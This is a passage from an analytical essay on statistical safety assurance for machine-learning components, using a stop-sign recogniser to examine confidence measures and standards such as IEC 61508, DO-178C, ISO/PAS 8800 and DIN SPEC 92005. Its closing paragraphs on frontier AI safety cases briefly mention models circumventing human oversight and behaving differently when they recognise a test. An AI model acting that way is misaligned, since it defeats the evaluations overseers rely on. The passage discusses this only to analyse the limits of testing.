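Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a system has a low probability of failure on demand because it "passed *N* tests". Almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if nobody counts the failures in between. They therefore change the statement to say that the system handled *N* successive demands without a failure and that no other failures occurred. They then ask whether the method of judging the test outcomes was sound. It worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed, and this evidence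 does not cover the new ones. The finished argument has one part for the statistical bound and another for doubts about the test itself.

To judge whether evidence separates a claim from its opposite, they suggest the measure

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim. It is 0 if the evidence is equally probable either way, and close to 1 if it would be very unlikely were the claim false. Take the earlier estimate of a 10 per cent error rate in fog, and a test in which the recogniser makes at most two errors on 20 foggy images. This result has a probability of 68 per cent if the estimate is right and 21 per cent if the true rate is 20 per cent, so the measure is 0.53. For at most 20 errors on 200 images, it is almost 1. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact figures here, but the example shows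 why the smaller test deserves little weight.

They also recommend asking a separate team to argue the opposite of the main claim. For the recogniser, that team might collect images of half-hidden signs and look for ones it misses without giving a warning. Finding one common condition in which warnings almost never appear would be enough to reopen the safety case.

Numbers can still help once this work is done, but they are hard to combine. If an argument needs all six claims in the table and the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in each, the doubts could add up to 6 per cent. The planning value for a bound of 0.002 would then be about 0.062. Keeping it near 0.0021 would require less than 0.002 per cent doubt about each claim, which no expert could credibly state. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts, but they no longer generally do, because the resulting confidence is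 nearly always very low and hardly reflects the argument's structure.

The calculation depends on how the claims relate. For claims about separate hazards, it is an average weighted by risk. For a sequence in which each step depends on the one before, it is a product. The second rule applies to a case by Barrett and colleagues for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The assessors were 48 per cent confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyberattack in time, 81 per cent confident that staff would then update the safety case, and 56 per cent confident that they would then take the system offline. The product is about 22 per cent, whereas adding the doubts gives a lower limit of zero. A warning followed by a driver's response has the same structure, so multiplying is right there too, provided the response rate comes from cases in which the recogniser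 missed a sign.

Averaging confidence is riskier because one very weak claim among many strong ones could leave the overall figure high, as Graydon and Holloway showed when they examined twelve methods of quantifying confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would have rejected the weak claim before anyone calculated an average. This deals with very weak claims but helps less with a claim that reviewers accept at, say, 90 per cent. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby average confidences of 97, 99 and 92 per cent in test results, a specification and the judge of the tests to get 96 per cent. If the argument needs all three, the cautious figure is 88 per cent. They acknowledge that these claims depend on each other and then model them with a Bayesian network. In that model, which uses invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33 per cent of the time, partly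 because the judge is unreliable. Checking first that the specification is testable reduces this to 13 per cent.

Burton and Herd focus more on what kind of doubt remains than on how to combine the figures. They define the assurance gap as the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation, and describe it using four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first is chance variation in the world, and the second is the limited strength of a measurement, which a confidence interval can express. The third is whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence would be relevant.

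The limit of 149 misses deals with the first two levels. The third level concerns whether the 100,000 images represent German streets, and the fourth concerns whether the developers have thought of every condition that could hide a sign. Collecting more images of familiar conditions will not resolve the fourth. On this view, a strong argument leaves only mild uncertainty at all four levels. Burton and Herd note that numerical confidence scores for whole arguments also depend on subjective judgements, so a score cannot replace examining the uncertainty at each level.

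Kläs and colleagues are right to include measurable doubts, such as label errors and border crossings, in the calculation, because the table then shows how much of the permitted failure rate each one takes up. Doubts at the fourth level do not belong in the calculation. In the stop-sign example, an expert assigns a probability of 0.0005 to all the situations that nobody has imagined. That figure is a guess, and it takes up a quarter of the permitted failure rate.

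Burton and Herd's main remedy for such doubts is to simplify the task or the environment, then relax the restrictions as experience accumulates. For example, a vehicle that must detect every obstacle does not need a complete definition of a pedestrian. The stop-sign vehicle could likewise slow down at every junction on its map until the recogniser or the driver confirmed that it had priority. A snow-covered sign that nobody had photographed would then be less dangerous, because a "no sign" output alone would no longer let the vehicle drive through.

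## What do standards and regulators require?

No standard required the target of 0.002 or the confidence level of 99.99 per cent that Kläs and colleagues chose for their stop-sign argument. Older safety standards contain numerical failure targets but were not written with learned components in mind. Newer documents on machine learning mostly call for developers to set and justify their own targets.

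Laws are binding, but standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. Guidance and technical reports describe good practice without setting requirements.

### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. Each level has a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which applies to functions that rarely have to act, and a range for dangerous failures per hour, which applies to functions that act often or continuously. An annex on existing software states how much failure-free operation would justify each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures, and the table shows those for 95 per cent confidence.

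| Level | Pfd | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

The amounts for 99 per cent confidence are about 50 per cent larger than those for 95 per cent. Daniels and Tudor's figure for level 1 in hours is smaller at 99 per cent than at 95, which must be a misprint. The failure ranges themselves have no confidence level. The annex is informative, so a developer can claim to follow the standard without using the annex.

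The annex is stricter than it first appears because it uses the strict end of each level rather than the upper limit. At level 2, 3,000 demands without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the pfd is below the strict end, 0.001. Showing that it is below the upper limit, 0.01, would take only 300. This tenfold margin protects against some of the doubt about the claim, but it protects less at higher levels. If a designer knows only that the pfd is below the strict end with 99 per cent confidence, the worst-case planning value is about 0.011 at level 2, just over the upper limit, and about 0.01 at level 4, a hundred times the upper limit. A fixed confidence level is therefore least adequate for the most demanding targets.

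The stop-sign recogniser's target of 0.002 would fall within level 2 if demands were rare. But if the vehicle meets one stop sign an hour, the target allows 0.002 unwarned misses per hour, which is 200 times the upper limit of level 1. The recogniser could not perform such a function alone, so the map, other sensors and the driver would have to provide the remaining risk reduction.

IEC 61508's ranges apply to whole safety functions. For the software inside them, the standard recommends development and testing techniques, hence Kläs and colleagues' observation that safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software. IEC 61508 recommends one of these techniques, probabilistic testing, most strongly at level 4, where a single system would need about 342,000 years to accumulate three billion hours of operation.

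### Aviation and the case against software failure rates

In aviation, by contrast, RTCA/DO-178C, which sets out how to develop aircraft software, assigns each program a level based on how serious its failure would be, but warns engineers not to derive a failure rate from that level. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, on the grounds that available methods did not give trustworthy results.

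Daniels and Tudor defend this position. They object to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. For example, a program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the usual formula would have supported a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.00013 per hour.

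The example is a better warning about test data than an argument against probability. Four years of consecutive hours are not a random sample of all the hours in which the program will run, because leap days make up one day in 1,461 and this sample contained none. For the stop-sign recogniser, a tester can largely avoid this problem by choosing images from many dates, places and kinds of weather. But nobody can sample a sign design that does not exist yet, so the objection still partly holds.

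Daniels and Tudor also point out that a reliability claim applies only to the version tested, on the hardware used in the test. After any change, the developer must restart testing unless they can justify keeping the old results. For conventional software, they can sometimes justify this by showing that the change affects only one function, but each retraining of a network may require a new test.

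DO-178C instead relies on evidence from a disciplined development process, which works best when engineers know exactly what the software should do. Such evidence is less useful for a stop-sign recogniser, which has no complete specification. Daniels and Tudor report that even for conventional flight controls, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does not accept process evidence as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable them all. One of them attended a meeting where the agency explained this position. The agency requires independence but does not prescribe separately written versions of a program. Its reasoning supports giving the stop-sign vehicle a second source of information, however good the recogniser's test results are.

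### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the voluntary specification closest to the stop-sign example. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough.

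The ISO specification contains no universal failure target because, according to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument. It discusses both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and has a section on deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty.

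*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) described a drawback of this flexibility. When a developer's argument combines measurements with qualitative reasons, it is not always clear how much remaining risk the developer has argued for, and working it out often depends on expert judgement. The paper also found no agreement in industry about which methods were sufficient for evaluating a learned component in a safety-critical setting.

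*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, guides developers through the stages of building a learned component and shows them how to develop the assurance case at each stage. Developers are expected to return to earlier stages as they learn more, and to consider safety only in the context of the whole system and its intended use. AMLAS is guidance, so developers can use it with any standard or none.

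ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. Work on a companion report of examples began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Stop signs under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example, applying part of the specification to a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The vehicle's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. If they allowed one miss and the vehicle encountered 500 stop signs in that distance, the target miss rate would be 0.002 per sign, the same as in the argument of Kläs and colleagues.

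Hawkins then turns the vehicle's needs into requirements for single video frames. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The rest of the system combines the frames, so a few missed frames may not matter.

How much missed detections matter depends on whether they cluster. Suppose a vehicle takes 20 frames of each sign and must detect it in at least ten. If the misses are independent, the vehicle overlooks about one sign in two billion. If the detector finds some signs in every frame and others in none, the vehicle overlooks one in 20, which is 25 times the target of 0.002. Because both detectors satisfy the 95 per cent per-frame requirement, a developer also needs to test the miss rate per sign, counting each approach to a sign as one case.

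The requirement for false detections states a probability that is easy to misread. When no sign is present, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that false detections may occur in at most 1 per cent of frames. But it could also be read as forbidding only false detections in which the model's confidence is above 99 per cent. A model whose confidence never exceeded 98 per cent would then comply even if it falsely detected a stop sign in every frame.

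For testing, Hawkins combines the requirements into one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The adversarially trained robot of Dong and colleagues, which scored 0.79 on stop signs, would fail. A system can miss more signs and still keep the same score if it makes fewer false detections, so Hawkins asks the developer to justify that 0.90 is enough to meet the original requirements.

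None of these requirements includes a confidence level, and adding one would change what counts as a pass. The example starts with about 52,000 German images of 43 kinds of sign and sets aside a fifth of them for internal tests. If those were divided equally among the kinds, about 242 would show stop signs. A detector that only has to find the sign in 95 per cent of these images can miss 12. If the developer wants 99 per cent confidence that it would find at least 95 per cent in use, it can miss only four, even if all the images are independent.

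Hawkins requires the score of 0.90 to hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, although some will be impossible. Confirming the 95 per cent detection rate with 99 per cent confidence in every combination would take at least 90 images per combination, or about 156,000 in all. Hawkins asks for data on each viable combination and fills gaps with synthetic images. These can reveal weaknesses, but they support an estimate of the failure rate only if they are as hard as real images.

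People who did not develop the detector prepare its final test data and add extra images of difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The extra images make faults easier to find, but they also make difficult conditions more common in the test than on the road. The share of missed signs in the test is therefore not the probability of failure on demand (pfd), unless the developer weights each condition by how often it occurs on the road.

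Hawkins also restates several duties from ISO/PAS 8800 that support the claims in the earlier argument. Developers must report any part of the input space where the component does not meet its requirements, assess differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle, and specify what the system needs to stay safe during operation. In the example, image processing can reject frames that are too dark or noisy and put the vehicle into a safe state. This is a simple form of warning, but the example sets no target for how many misses it should catch.

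### Specifications for uncertainty estimates

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers more industries but imposes fewer requirements. It describes methods and risks for AI that performs a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and for AI used in developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies into classes, and existing safety standards are enough for the easiest class. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition under the same title in 2024.

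The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements as well as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* was a working draft in May 2024. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a comprehensive guide for developers of safety-related systems that covers all types of AI and includes material specific to machine learning.

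*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or DIN SPEC 92005, from Germany's standards institute, is the document that deals most directly with run-time uncertainty. It is entirely about quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. Its chapter of requirements and recommendations has separate sections on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, which is sensible because an estimate can satisfy one of these and fail another. The chapter has no separate section on coverage, the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

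The specification illustrates its approach with a landing drone and with traffic-sign recognition, where it uses an uncertainty wrapper. Fraunhofer IESE's publication *DIN SPEC 92005* recommends the specification and says that Kläs, who developed wrappers, was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it. He acknowledges that this makes him somewhat biased. The traffic-sign example shows how a developer might meet the requirements, but it is not independent evidence that wrappers work.

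DIN lists DIN SPEC 92005 as current. A consortium wrote and approved it, so it does not have the standing of a European harmonised standard, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law.

### What is binding, and what is still missing

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding law and requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also monitor the system after release. These duties do not apply yet. The articles on accuracy and robustness set no failure rate, confidence level or calibration test. The duties would not apply directly to the stop-sign recogniser, because the Act leaves road vehicles and aircraft to separate approval laws.

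The voluntary documents go further on some points, including monitoring. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting data from vehicles in use, retraining and renewed approval, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025) deals with performance that declines without any attack on the system.

| Point of comparison | Most specific provision | Force | Left to the developer |
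|---|---|---|---|
| A failure target | Ranges in IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | The share of the target that a learned component may use |
| A confidence level | 95 or 99 per cent in an annex to IEC 61508 | Informative | Whether to use either |
| Valid run-time estimates | Sections on confidence, calibration and overconfidence in DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary specification | Whether to adopt the specification |
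| Monitoring after release | Field data and re-evaluation in ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | How to find failures that nobody reports |

A developer could combine these documents, taking a target from the vehicle's safety analysis, a confidence level from statistics and the checks on warnings from DIN SPEC 92005. But this would be the developer's own choice, and a competitor could follow ISO/PAS 8800 with a different target and a weaker statistical test. A customer comparing their vehicles would therefore need to see both assurance arguments to learn what failure rate each developer had demonstrated.

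### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to adopt assurance cases from these older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about such safety cases "nascent". They say a safety case must show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The context of use is difficult to specify for a general-purpose model. A stop-sign recogniser has one task and a describable set of roads, so its developer can estimate an operational profile. A language model may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) differs between them, so a single figure for the model would mean little unless it was clear whose use it described.

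Safety cases for these models can still contain numbers, but they may not be failure rates. The 22 per cent in the case by Barrett and colleagues, for example, is experts' confidence in a chain of events. It was not measured on representative demands and has no statistical confidence level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's law on frontier AI and those that the EU AI Act classes as general-purpose models with systemic risk. It also draws on voluntary standards, including ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages AI. Good management makes it more likely that someone will run the right tests and act on the results, but it does not establish how often a model fails.

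The framework also covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, because of the risk of a model circumventing human oversight. Statistical testing is least reliable for this kind of risk, because if a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the test demands would no longer represent its use.
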